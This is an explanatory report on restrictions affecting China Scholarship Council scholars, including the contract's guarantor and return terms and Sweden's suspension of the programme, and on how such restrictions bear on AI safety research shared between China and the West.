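# Research security restrictions on state-sponsored scholars and their effect on AI safety collaboration

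## State-sponsored scholars and the rules meant to keep research secure

A state-sponsored scholar is a student or researcher abroad whose home government pays for the stay. Many governments run such schemes. The China Scholarship Council (CSC), a body under the Ministry of Education, runs China's largest. In recent years, some universities and governments in Europe and the United States have turned CSC grant holders away or begun to screen them. They cite research security, which covers measures against unwanted transfer of knowledge, foreign interference and the misuse of research, and which the Dutch call knowledge security. The same rules apply to AI safety research, meaning technical work on making AI systems reliable, understandable, controllable and hard to misuse, although few of their writers had that field in mind.

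Much of the worry concerns dual-use research, which has both civilian and military applications. For example, software that finds tumours in scans is similar to software that finds vehicles in satellite images. The Chinese government deliberately blurs the line between civilian and military work. Its policy of military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping raised to a national strategy in the mid-2010s, aims to move technology, people and money between civilian institutions and the armed forces. Western officials therefore look hardest at the Seven Sons of National Defence, seven universities with close ties to the military and its industry: Beihang University, Beijing Institute of Technology, Harbin Engineering University, Harbin Institute of Technology, Northwestern Polytechnical University, Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, and Nanjing University of Science and Technology. All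 seven also produce a great deal of ordinary civilian science, so it is hard to tell from a degree alone whether a graduate has been involved in military work.

### The China Scholarship Council

The Ministry of Education founded the CSC in 1996 to fund Chinese citizens going abroad and foreigners coming to China. Fedasiuk (2020), in *The China Scholarship Council*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, reports that new scholarships for study abroad rose from 12,000 in 2012 to 30,000 in 2016, then levelled off. In 2018 about 65,000 Chinese students abroad, seven per cent of the total, received public money. Intakes were smaller in the pandemic years. Radio Free Asia's *Tens of thousands of students pledge loyalty to Beijing before arriving abroad* reports that 27,000 places were planned for 2021, and d'Hooghe and Martin (2024), in *Dutch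 collaboration with PhD students sponsored by the China Scholarship Council*, a study for the Clingendael Institute in The Hague, report 19,000 scholarships in 2022 and 25,000 planned for 2023. Most Chinese students abroad are not funded by the CSC. Zou (2026), in *Over 570,000 Chinese students pursue overseas studies in 2025*, reports an official total of 570,600, so even at its 2018 size the CSC would fund little more than a tenth of them.

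It plays a larger part in research than that share suggests, because it favours people who do research. Fedasiuk found that the yearly quota for doctoral students in its largest postgraduate programme rose from 5,000 in 2015 to 8,500 in 2020.

The destinations of CSC holders are harder to establish. Fedasiuk put the number in the United States at around 26,000 by assuming that they spread across countries as other Chinese students do, which is probably wrong. According to d'Hooghe and Martin, the Netherlands, with about 2,200 CSC doctoral students in 2023, ranked fourth among host countries, behind Britain, Russia and Germany and ahead of the United States. Either Fedasiuk's estimate was too high or the number in the United States fell steeply after 2020. In both cases, the scheme involves Europe more than one would expect from the American debate about it.

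The grant provides a return flight and a stipend, which must cover living costs, health insurance, registration, books and laboratory fees. When d'Hooghe and Martin wrote, the stipend in the Netherlands was €1,350 a month, below the €1,508.22 income that the Dutch immigration service required. The main doctoral programme doesn't pay tuition, so applicants must show that the host will waive the fees or that someone else will pay them. However, the China Scholarship Council's *2026 年创新型人才国际合作培养项目指南*, a guide to joint training programmes with foreign institutions, allows the council to pay tuition in some fields that the state urgently needs.

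### How a placement works

The China Scholarship Council's *2026年国家建设高水平大学公派研究生项目指南* (2026), the guide to its main doctoral programme, requires applicants to have an admission letter or a formal invitation from a foreign supervisor before the council will consider their application. The foreign university has therefore made its academic choice before the council reviews the applicant.

The home institution then vets the applicant's academic record, health, research plan, political thinking and moral character. Under Beihang University's *2026年国家公派研究生项目选派工作手册* (2026), a handbook for its own applicants, at least three full professors score the research plan of each applicant who will spend part of a Chinese doctorate abroad, and the deputy Party secretary of the student's school signs a separate assessment of politics and conduct. After selection, the home institution must keep track of the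 student's thinking and hold back anyone who gives cause for concern.

CSC experts then judge the applicant, the standing of the host and supervisor, and whether the state urgently needs the field. Beihang's handbook lists the priorities as applied basic research, major national science projects, key and frontier technologies, modern engineering and disruptive innovation. AI fits several of these, though the list names no discipline. To keep scholars from clustering, the CSC will in principle fund no more than two new students of the same type under one foreign supervisor.

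Results come out at the end of May. Successful applicants sign a contract with the CSC, travel, and register with the Chinese embassy or consulate within ten days of arrival, which sets the stipend's start date. When they finish, they go home and have three months to log their return on a government platform.

A host university may know little about the political conditions attached to a China Scholarship Council (CSC) scholarship. D'Hooghe and Martin describe three ways a CSC scholar can come to a Dutch university: an individual application under the general programme, a contract between the university and the CSC, or a framework agreement between a Chinese and a Dutch university. Six Dutch universities had contracts with the CSC, and the researchers found no political conditions in any of the contracts. The conditions are in documents that bind the student and that the host does not sign.

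### What the scholar signs

The fullest public text of the contract for China Scholarship Council (CSC) scholars is CSET's *China Scholarship Council Subsidized Study Abroad Agreement* (2020), which translates a scanned copy printed in 2018. The scan came from the blog of someone who appears to be a Chinese doctoral student or postdoc. CSET had seen several versions online and chose the most detailed, so other scholars may have signed a shorter one. The CSC, the student, two guarantors, the notary and the home institution each get one of six originals. The foreign university doesn't get one, although the CSC may send a copy to institutions in the host country if the student fails to return.

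In the contract, students agree not to "harm the interests and security of the motherland", to protect its honour, and to "obey the guidance and management of embassies (consulates) abroad". They must also follow the laws of both countries and the rules of the host institution, but the contract gives no guidance on conflicts between these obligations. It does not mention the Communist Party. Support for the Party's leadership is an eligibility condition in the CSC's yearly selection guide, and its wording has barely changed. The PIE News' *China Scholarship Council* (2023) quotes it from the 2020 guidelines, and d'Hooghe and Martin quote it from the 2023 guide. It also appears in China University of Petroleum's *2025 年 CSC 国家公派出国留学项目信息汇总* and in a notice to university teachers from Changchun University of Science and Technology (2026). Press accounts of a signed "loyalty pledge" often treat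 the guide and the contract as one document. The distinction may matter little in practice, because the China Scholarship Council's 2026 doctoral guide allows the CSC to stop and reclaim funding from scholarship holders who no longer meet the selection conditions.

Scholars disagree about what such words mean in practice. In Times Higher Education's *Universities ‘in tricky position’ on Chinese student contracts* (2023), Yu-Hua Chen of Akita International University called the expected loyalty a "moving target" that could range from staying away from protests to industrial espionage. Kerry Brown of King's College London thought the fears were overblown. None of the CSC students Brown had supervised ever mentioned a restriction, and they complained of having too little contact with the administrators. Brown's experience is some evidence about ordinary cases, but a student under pressure from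 a consulate has good reasons not to tell a supervisor.

The reporting requirements are more concrete. A student who has not registered with the embassy after a month can lose the grant. Doctoral students undergo an annual review from their second year. The China Scholarship Council's *出国留学人员须知*, an undated handbook for grant holders, adds that postgraduates not under review send the embassy a report each semester, countersigned by their foreign supervisor, while postdocs and visiting scholars report every three months. Grant holders also need the embassy's approval to change host institution, to extend their stay or, for postgraduates, to attend an academic conference in a third country. Much of this resembles what any funder requires, but here grant holders report to a diplomatic mission, and d'Hooghe and Martin's interviews confirmed that Chinese officials monitor CSC students in the Netherlands.

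For a serious breach of contract, the CSC can reclaim everything it paid and add damages of up to 30 per cent of that amount. For a lesser breach, it can demand up to 20 per cent of the funding. Serious breaches include damaging the national interest, changing visa type or nationality without permission, dropping out without good reason, refusing the annual review, and returning more than three months late or not at all. The handbook puts four years in a Western country at about 550,000 yuan, so a scholar could owe up to about 715,000 yuan, or roughly 100,000 US dollars at the rate CSET used. (Radio Free Asia reported that guarantors repay about a third of the funding, which fits the damages without the principal.) The CSC can sue in Chinese courts and reserves the right to publish defaulters' names. It can also be lenient. When a Dutch university asked what would happen to students who took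 longer than their four years, the Chinese embassy answered that those who had done their best would face no consequences.

Two guarantors are each liable for the whole debt. They must be Chinese citizens with steady incomes, and neither may be the student's spouse. They are often close relatives. Under the 2018 text, a guarantor who goes abroad for more than three months must be replaced, which is milder than the ban on leaving China described in some reports. Universitetsläraren's *UKÄ critical of higher education institutions regarding scholarships from China*, on a legal review by the Swedish higher education authority, describes the rule as a prohibition, and the contracts in Sweden may have had stricter wording.

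Finally, the scholar must return to China and work there for at least two years, without leaving for more than three months at a time except on an employer's business. Fedasiuk doubted that this clause achieves much, because more than 85 per cent of Chinese science and engineering doctoral students in the United States intend to stay there. But most of the students covered by that figure never signed a CSC contract, so it does not measure how many CSC scholars break theirs.

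Several terms vary by year and programme:

- Guarantors: the China Scholarship Council's *《资助出国留学协议书》签约、公证办法*, another version of the signing rules, has an age limit of 55 and a cash deposit. The 2018 contract has a limit of 60 and no deposit. The 2026 doctoral guide keeps the contract and the penalties but does not mention guarantors, which leaves open whether the newest contracts still require them.
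- Changing university without permission: a serious breach in the 2018 contract, a lesser one in the handbook.
- Return: some contracts let a new doctor stay on as a postdoc for up to two years before the duty begins. Undergraduates on short exchanges owe no service, and neither do winners of the CSC's prize for self-funded students.
- Acknowledgement: in 2018 scholars had to name the CSC in their papers. The 2026 guide only encourages it, so counts of CSC-funded papers may start to miss some.

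### Leakage, coercion and free labour

Objections to the CSC mix three concerns that call for different remedies.

Knowledge leakage is the passing of sensitive research knowledge to a foreign state or its military, lawfully or not. The CSC scheme is meant to transfer some knowledge, as are other scholarships that require students to return home. Whether the transfer does harm depends on what the scholar learned and who employs them afterwards. Fedasiuk found that 15 of the 122 joint training programmes the CSC approved in 2019 involved Chinese institutions under American export restrictions or with strong ties to the defence industry. These institutions included five of the Seven Sons. He could not confirm that the foreign partners ever set the programmes up. Dutch universities told d'Hooghe and Martin that leakage mattered less with CSC doctoral students, because their research is usually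 far from application, but the universities benefit from that research and so have an interest in thinking this. The Dutch intelligence service has named China the largest threat to the country's knowledge security, but that judgement is not about this scholarship. Refusing CSC money also does not address the scientists and engineers, at least 2,500 of them, whom the People's Liberation Army has sent abroad under its own sponsorship.

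Coercion threatens the scholar's own freedom and can harm the scholar even if no secrets are passed on. A doctoral student whose parents have guaranteed a debt worth several years' income will hesitate to refuse a consulate's request for laboratory data or the names of classmates at a demonstration. D'Hooghe and Martin heard this concern most from staff in the humanities and social sciences. Some supervisors said they steer CSC students away from sensitive topics to protect them, and that this had already led to self-censorship in the choice of subjects.

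The last concern is that the host relies on labour it does not pay for. ScienceGuide's *Chinese PhD in the Netherlands*, based on interviews with ten CSC doctoral students, explains the incentive: most Dutch doctoral candidates are salaried employees covered by a collective agreement, while CSC holders count as students, and the university collects €77,400 from the ministry for each completed doctorate. Most universities told d'Hooghe and Martin that the gain is small after paying for supervision and laboratories. Dependence is concentrated in particular faculties and departments. In eleven of them, CSC students made up more than 15 per cent of all doctoral students, enough to cause problems if the Chinese or Dutch government stopped them from coming.

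Pay supplements address only the low pay. In 2016 the University of Groningen began adding €500 a month to CSC stipends, to bring each student to at least €1,700, and other Dutch universities now pay supplements too. This gives students enough to live on and means the university pays something for their work. But the guarantors remain liable, the reports still go to the embassy, and the students work in the same laboratories on the same problems. Replacing the whole grant would not end the contract either. Under the text that CSET translated, a student who gives up CSC money for another scholarship needs the CSC's consent and must still spend the required two years in China.

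### Five instruments

Universities and governments have five main ways to restrict these exchanges, and each depends on a different fact about the person or the work.

| Instrument | Who decides | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a funder | The university, sometimes a single faculty | Funder: the applicant holds a CSC grant |
| Screening individuals | The university, or a ministry where the law provides for it | Field, weighed with former university, funder or nationality |
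| Visa rules | The host country's government | Nationality, combined with former university or field |
| Export controls | A licensing authority, such as the US Commerce Department | The technology, then the recipient's nationality or employer |
| Funding bans and sanctions | Legislatures, funding agencies, finance ministries | Employer or partner institution, usually by name on a list |

Only refusing a funder directly addresses the contract, and therefore coercion and unpaid labour. The other four measures mainly aim to prevent leakage or cut off particular organisations, and they can restrict people who have no foreign state sponsor.

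Two people might apply to the same European group working on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained AI model. One has a linguistics degree from a civilian university and a China Scholarship Council (CSC) grant. The other studied control engineering at Beihang and pays their own way. A university that refuses CSC money would turn away the linguist and admit the engineer. A screening office that looks at field and former university would probably do the opposite.

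## AI safety research shared between China and the West

The interpretability group would lose a possible colleague whichever of the two applicants the university turned away. The wider field's loss from many such decisions depends on what safety researchers in China and the West contribute to each other's work, and on how much of that requires travel.

### What safety researchers exchange

Interpretability researchers record a model's internal activity while it processes a text, look for patterns that correspond to a concept or a step of reasoning, and then alter those patterns to see whether the output changes. They need the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Leading companies keep the weights of their strongest models private, so outsiders mostly work on open-weight models, which anyone can download. A student in Beijing and a student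 in Amsterdam can run the same experiment on the same model without being in contact, and learn of each other's results through papers and shared code. Working in the same group would also give them unpublished results, daily supervision and often the use of the host's computers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out that some safety research needs a great deal of computing power because the models are so large.

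Evaluations of dangerous capabilities test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. Evaluators write sets of test questions, attack the model as a hostile user would (red-teaming), or run uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Question sets and test software are easy to share. Britain's AI Safety Institute published its evaluation software, Inspect, and a group of national institutes used it in a joint trial alongside a similar tool from Singapore. Testing a model before its release is harder to arrange because the developer must give the testers access. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024.

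Robustness researchers try to make models behave well on inputs that differ from their training data and on inputs designed to fool them. Jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a chatbot's safeguards, are the best-known example of the second kind. These researchers exchange attack code, collections of difficult inputs and proposed defences, and publish most of it. Anyone can rerun a published attack on another open-weight model.

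Verification is the least mature of these fields, and the one where a rival's participation matters most. If two governments agreed to limit the computing power used to train a single model, each would want to check the other's data centres without exposing its own. Bucknall and colleagues discuss hardware that could verify how much computation took place, audits whose results an outsider could confirm, and ways to check that a developer trained a model on the data it named. Neither government would have much reason to trust a method the other had built alone, so there is a good case for developing the methods jointly and in the open. The collaborators would exchange designs and source code, and might one day admit inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent during the Cold War by testing nuclear verification methods together, and in the early 1960s the Americans also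 gave the Soviets basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised detonation. Bucknall and colleagues judge that rivals could work together more easily on verification than on evaluations, and they don't assess interpretability separately.

### Who writes papers with whom

The most direct evidence on joint safety research is a chart published by Bucknall and colleagues in April 2025. It shows the yearly percentage of co-authorship between American safety researchers and each partner country. China overtook Britain as the largest partner in 2017 and remained so through 2022, the last year with complete data. But a large majority of American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

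The data come from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of CSET. No journal or subject category identifies AI safety research, so the observatory defined it as research on making AI systems work as intended, with few harmful side effects, in real-world use. CSET staff applied this definition to a sample of articles by hand. The observatory then built simple labelling rules from keywords and other clues such as publication year, and kept the rules that were right about at least 74 per cent of the articles they selected. It used these rules to label a larger set of articles, trained a classifier on that set, and ran the classifier on all the English-language AI articles in its database.

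The Emerging Technology Observatory calls its definition of AI safety "broad by design". It covers robustness, explainability, alignment with human intentions, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. It also covers undesired bias, the training of users and much of human-computer interaction, but excludes most work on privacy and most policy research. The prominent clusters of papers in *The state of global AI safety research*, the first edition of the observatory's counts, included data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias. Some people use "AI safety" to mean keeping very capable systems under control. The 2017 finding is about a larger field that includes that work.

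The ranking of US research partners can differ between parts of that field. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on AI bias, found that researchers in the United States had co-written 29 papers with researchers in Britain, 17 with researchers in Canada, 14 with researchers in Germany and 13 with researchers in China. These numbers are small and depend on how the study defined its subject, but they are reason enough not to assume that China is the main US partner in interpretability or dangerous-capability evaluations.

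The Emerging Technology Observatory assigns each paper to the countries of its authors' institutions, according to the *Documentation* for its cross-border data. An article by authors at New York University, Oxford and Peking University counts once for each of the three pairs of countries. The observatory drops any pair with fewer than 25 joint papers in a year because errors in the data could badly distort such a small count. Its sources also miss many publications in Chinese. This probably lowers China's total more than the count of joint papers, because researchers who write with Americans usually do so in English.

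The Emerging Technology Observatory has also counted each country's safety articles in three successive editions, and the figures change enough between editions to warrant caution. *Still a drop in the bucket* gives the second edition's figures, and the observatory has since put newer ones online. The last total below is calculated from the country counts.

| Years covered | Safety articles | With authors at American institutions | With authors at Chinese institutions |
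|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | 21% | 12% |

Changes in the data must explain much of the fall in the American figures in the third column. The earlier edition had about 13,500 American articles (30 per cent of 45,000), while the newest has only 11,829, although it covers later years in which American output was higher. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* reports improvements to the records of where authors work, and its *Documentation* of the tracker that Bucknall and colleagues used lists a major data update in October 2025, after their paper came out. The same chart drawn from today's data might show China overtaking Britain in a different year.

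Comparisons within the newest edition are safer. Between 2019 and 2024 the yearly number of safety articles rose by 66 per cent in the United States and by 365 per cent in China. Tsinghua University, with 588 articles, was second only to Carnegie Mellon, with 646, and ranked first for highly cited articles. The Chinese Academy of Sciences was third overall. Among companies, Tencent had 162 articles and Alibaba 125, about as many as Meta. In the second edition, safety made up only about two per cent of all AI research, and Chinese institutions had a smaller share of it than of AI research generally. Even so, China is the second-largest producer of safety research, and Western researchers who lost contact with Chinese researchers could still read their papers but would lose touch with a fast-growing part of the field.

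Across AI as a whole, American and Chinese researchers appear to write many papers together, but these are a small share of the total. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) reports more than 46,000 joint papers in a decade, the most of any pair of countries. Knight's *An analysis of 5,290 AI research papers at NeurIPS*, written for WIRED, found that 141 papers at that leading machine learning conference, or 2.7 per cent, had authors from both countries. The year before, it was 134 of 4,497, or 3.0 per cent. Llama, Meta's open-weight model, appeared in 106 of the Chinese papers, so Chinese researchers who may have no American colleague still have access to American models. Joint papers do seem to be worthwhile, as *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, by AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, found that the two countries'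 AI research has more impact when they work together.

### Dialogues, reports and institutes

Bucknall and colleagues use "collaboration" to mean pursuing a goal together and "coordination" to mean agreeing on a goal but pursuing it separately. Joint papers are collaboration, but most other contact between China and the West on AI safety is closer to coordination.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are meetings of senior scientists from China and the West. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects their early statements. In 2023 the participants asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and proposed red lines that would require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them. In 2024 they warned that unsafe AI could pose catastrophic or even existential risks within our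 lifetimes. The signatories included Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua, HongJiang Zhang of the Beijing Academy of AI, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. At a later meeting in Venice, participants named verification as a promising subject for joint work.

A few signatures can't show how widely Chinese scientists share these worries. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so they were bound to find some. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) drew on a wider range of research papers, public statements and government documents, and found growing evidence that concern about such risks had spread in China over the previous two years. This is encouraging for Western researchers because it means people in China are working on the same problems.

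The International AI Safety Report comes closest to an assessment of the evidence that China and the West share. Britain's technology ministry led the work, and 30 countries, including the United States and China, backed the interim edition of May 2024, as did the European Union and the United Nations. A full edition followed in 2025. The report reviews published research, so contributors need neither secret data nor access to unreleased models. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as proof that very different states can build a common scientific understanding, though they worry that governments could steer such projects toward their own interests.

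Contact between governments has been much less steady. AI reached the agenda of an American-Chinese summit only in 2023. Officials held a dedicated meeting in Geneva in May 2024, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI at the UN Security Council in September 2025, while China argued for multilateral oversight. Two years earlier, their positions had been reversed. It also describes the renaming of "safety" institutions as a move away from the idea of a shared risk.

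The talks resumed in 2026. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that the two countries agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to hold new talks on AI safety, and that former American officials valued the talks as a source of insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, which is as much an intelligence benefit as a scientific one. After Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a round in November, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported a new channel for handling AI-related incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 11 November that the dialogue had begun. An incident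 channel could create work for safety researchers, because the two sides will find it hard to use without agreeing on what an AI incident is. None of these announcements mentions joint laboratories or exchanges of researchers.

Western institutes that want a Chinese partner now have a more obvious candidate. When the American and British governments set up AI safety institutes in late 2023, China had no single equivalent, so *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a review by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, looked for government-linked bodies that did similar work. It recommended the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within the industry ministry, for evaluations, and the government-backed Shanghai AI Lab for both evaluations and technical research. Both became founding members of the China AI Safety and Development Association,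 a network that Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, treat as China's safety institute. The newsletter AI Safety in China lists Tsinghua, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of AI and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences among the other founders. It also reports a speech in which Andrew Yao described the growth of technical safety teams in China.

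Students at these same institutions apply to Western groups, and their staff appear on joint papers. One ministry of a Western government could therefore be talking to the association while another screens applicants from its member universities.

Companies have a longer history of contact. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998 (now Microsoft Research Asia), and in 2015 a team there led by Kaiming He introduced residual networks, a design that made much deeper neural networks practical. This work shows what companies can achieve across the border, but it was general AI research rather than safety research. On safety, Chinese and Western companies have mostly acted in parallel. Several Western developers have published frameworks for managing the risks of their strongest models, and 17 Chinese companies signed safety commitments organised by CAICT.

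### What depends on students and visitors

Restrictions on doctoral students and visitors affect joint papers most directly, because doctoral students do much of the everyday work on them. Company research depends on these students indirectly, since laboratories recruit people with doctorates. The government dialogue, the Safety Report and the scientists' meetings rely on officials and senior researchers, who may need a short-term visa but not a scholarship. Researchers can use published papers, code and open weights from abroad without anyone travelling.

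The senior scientists were once students in the West, though. Yao earned doctorates at Harvard and the University of Illinois, Ya-Qin Zhang at George Washington University, and HongJiang Zhang at the Technical University of Denmark. People who have lived and worked on both sides are well placed to run these dialogues, although the dialogues might have happened without that experience. If fewer Chinese students train in the West now, the effect on such meetings might not show for twenty years.

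There is much less data on where Chinese AI researchers train and work than on papers. Wasil and Durgin cite an estimate that 26 per cent of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 came from China and 28 per cent from the United States, but it does not show where they live now. Most Chinese doctoral students across science and engineering in the United States intend to stay there, though not all of them may do so. Neither figure separates out people who work on safety. AlShebli and colleagues note that several recent policies discourage AI scientists from moving between the two countries.

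Counts of joint papers can't fill this gap, because they classify papers by institution, not nationality. If a Chinese doctoral student at Stanford publishes with an American supervisor, the paper counts as American with no foreign co-author. The large majority of American safety papers have no foreign partners, but many of them may have Chinese authors, so the chart by Bucknall and colleagues probably understates how much people from China contribute to American safety research. Counts can also overstate collaboration, since a single student's work can count as international if the student is on a joint programme and lists both a Chinese and a Dutch university.

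The Emerging Technology Observatory's figures also cannot show how many CSC scholars work on AI safety, because the Observatory tracks the countries of authors' institutions but not who paid for a stay. This report has no count to give, but a researcher could make a rough one by searching safety papers for acknowledgements of CSC funding. That count would be too low, since not every scholar names the funder, and it would depend heavily on the definition of safety.

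The effect on safety research can only be inferred. Many CSC scholars are in European doctoral programmes, and AI fits several of the fields the council favours, so some of them probably work on robustness, explainability or other topics within the observatory's broad definition. But safety is only about two per cent of AI research, so most universities that refuse CSC money probably turn away very few safety researchers in a given year, and some may turn away none. Losing one good applicant could still matter to a small interpretability group. CSC scholars must also return to China afterwards, so a university that turns one away may lose a future co-author there as well as a doctoral student.

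## Sweden: why the universities paused the Chinese scholarship

Swedish universities stopped taking doctoral students on China Scholarship Council (CSC) grants, one after another, between 2022 and 2024. They objected mainly to the students' working conditions and to a contract that the universities had no part in and mostly hadn't seen, and they did not accuse the students of spying.

### How the contracts came to light

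Universitetsläraren, a magazine owned by the Swedish university teachers' union, dates the discovery of the "secret agreements" to 2021. The PIE News' *Chinese students signing “loyalty” pledges before arrival in Sweden* (2023) traces it to a Lund University student who was struggling with exams and coursework. When staff advised the student not to continue, the student said quitting would cause big problems for the family in China, because relatives had signed a letter accepting liability for damages. David Gisselsson Nord, a vice-dean in medicine at Lund, said the university had never heard of such a contract. Staff first saw the documents when they asked to check another student's paperwork at enrolment.

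Parts of the sector had known about similar terms for years. In 2014 the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences asked the national association of universities how to handle foreign scholarships that required recipients to return home or repay money. The association gave the question to Kerstin Tham, a pro-vice-chancellor of the Karolinska Institute, and 35 of its 37 members answered her survey. Tham (2015), in *Stipendiefinansierad forskarutbildning*, recorded that Lund already knew CSC students had to go back to China. Karlstad University described a doctoral student, funded by a company in China, who would owe the whole grant plus 30 per cent in damages for breaking the agreement. The student's father was the guarantor. The agricultural university passed on scholarship holders' accounts of bribes and informal threats about repayment, without naming the holders' countries. Many universities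 knew roughly what foreign funders demanded, but told Tham that they generally had no access to the contracts.

The Karolinska Institute, a medical university in Stockholm, had one of the largest programmes. According to its *KI-China Scholarship Council (CSC) programme*, the agreement for 2020 to 2025 allowed up to 30 doctoral students, 20 postdocs and five visiting scholars a year. The CSC paid each of them 15,000 kronor a month. Supervisors had to top this up for postdocs and for doctoral students taking a Karolinska degree.

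Karolinska had been negotiating with the CSC since May 2022. Robert Harris, who was responsible for doctoral education there, told The PIE News that the university wanted to know what would count as a breach of contract and who would decide. It also wanted the CSC to accept that Swedish norms, including freedom of expression, applied to CSC scholars in Sweden. Harris described one clause that worried Karolinska as requiring students to repay if they did anything that contradicted the views of the Chinese state. Universitetsläraren reports that Karolinska paused the programme in 2022 because the CSC was unwilling to change the students' terms. But Harris was still describing the negotiations as unresolved in January 2023, so the CSC's refusal may have been less final at the time than Universitetsläraren's later account suggests.

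The story became public on 13 January 2023, when the newspaper Dagens Nyheter reported that it had identified at least 30 CSC students in Sweden who had signed such agreements. It named Karolinska, Lund, Uppsala University and KTH, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. Harris said the newspaper had the essence of the documents but not their exact wording. Gisselsson Nord objected most to the guarantors and compared the arrangement to a dictatorship holding a family hostage. Lund and Uppsala announced that they would end their involvement.

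KTH kept its programme open. Stefan Östlund, its vice-president for international relations, said KTH had never heard of a CSC student coming to harm because of the letters, though he could not be completely sure. He read the clause about the interests of the state as an instruction to behave well abroad.

Cancelling an agreement with the CSC did not necessarily keep out the scholars it funded. *Required*, an article on how the University of Gothenburg should deal with China, notes that Gothenburg had no central agreement with the council, but individual students could still come with CSC funding.

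### The regulator's legal reasoning

The Swedish Higher Education Authority (UKÄ) supervises how universities apply the law. After a supervisory case in 2022, it asked them about foreign scholarships, and it published its report in June 2024. The report's reasoning starts from the Higher Education Ordinance, the government regulation that binds state universities.

Under the ordinance, a doctoral student must normally be an employee of the university. A grant can cover the first year, after which the university must employ the student. Scholarship holders don't get the benefits and safety net that come with a Swedish job.

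The ordinance allows two exceptions, according to the University of Borås's guidance to applicants. A student may live on a scholarship within an aid or capacity-building programme, or within certain formal collaborations, such as EU-funded projects. In either case, the student's income must match an employed doctoral student's after-tax pay, and the university must secure the funding if it lapses for reasons beyond the student's control.

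UKÄ concluded that the CSC programme fits neither exception. China has its own research capacity, so a Swedish doctorate for a Chinese student is not capacity building, and the EU does not fund the CSC collaborations.

Even a scholarship that fits an exception must have reasonable terms, and a university cannot judge terms it does not know. UKÄ's *Universitetskanslersämbetets remissvar över Ansvarsfull internationalisering* (2024), a response to a government consultation, gives two examples of unreasonable terms, both of which are in the CSC contract. One is a duty to repay the scholarship if the student fails to reach the goals of the degree. The other is a duty to go home and work after the doctorate or repay the scholarship.

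On this reading, Swedish universities had broken the rules more than 100 times by admitting Chinese scholarship students. UKÄ had also given two separate grounds, which need different remedies. If the CSC published its contract and dropped the guarantors and the debts, the terms might become reasonable, but the programme would still fall outside the exceptions, so Karolinska's attempt to renegotiate could not have made the admissions lawful by itself.

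Earlier Swedish advice was more permissive than UKÄ's. Tham recommended that universities refuse any scholarship that a student would have to repay after failing academically, because examination is the university's responsibility. She would have let the student decide whether to accept a duty to return home and any penalty for breaking it. Stockholm University's *Regulations for scholarships with repayment requirements* (2020) adopted that distinction for the whole university, ten years after its science faculty had barred scholarships with repayment clauses altogether. Tham thought an adult's informed consent was enough to make conditions that apply after graduation acceptable, and UKÄ did not. UKÄ's position makes more sense if the exemption from employment is seen as the university's own act, for which it is responsible whatever the student has agreed to.

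None of this depends on the student's subject or on any risk of knowledge leakage. UKÄ also had little evidence of foreign pressure on research results. In its survey on academic freedom, published in May 2024, pressure from another state to censor findings was the least common of the situations it asked researchers about. But most respondents probably had no connection to the CSC, so the survey provides little evidence about scholars under contract to it.

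### KTH's defence and its halt

KTH admitted 12 more CSC doctoral students in 2024. That September, Östlund told Universitetsläraren that the ordinance was "ideological" in restricting scholarships and put Swedish universities at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. He thought it fair for a student to repay money in some cases, such as suspension for misconduct, and did not think that using guarantors was necessarily wrong. He also said that Swedish universities probably had to be prepared for some countries to make demands like the requirement to work in China for two years.

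The magazine then asked Östlund about three doctoral students whom KTH had admitted between 2021 and 2023 on Thai state scholarships. These scholarships oblige students to work for the Thai state for twice as long as they studied abroad, so a four-year doctorate requires eight years of service. A graduate who refuses may face a fine of three times the scholarship. Östlund thought eight years was far too long, but that students should be free to accept it if they saw it as a way to get an attractive education.

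The comparison shows that China's return duty is mild by international standards. Tham's survey had found a Brazilian funder that required a year of work at home for each year it paid for, a Pakistani student who owed five years of teaching, and a Costa Rican scholarship that required three years of work for each year of funding. Sweden's own aid agency, Sida, expected some of its scholars to return to their posts. If Swedish universities object to return duties as such, they have no reason to object only to China's. But the comparison is a weak defence of the CSC programme, because UKÄ's test would count against the Thai scholarship too. It also leaves out the political clause and the contact with the embassy, which had troubled Karolinska and the press at least as much as the money.

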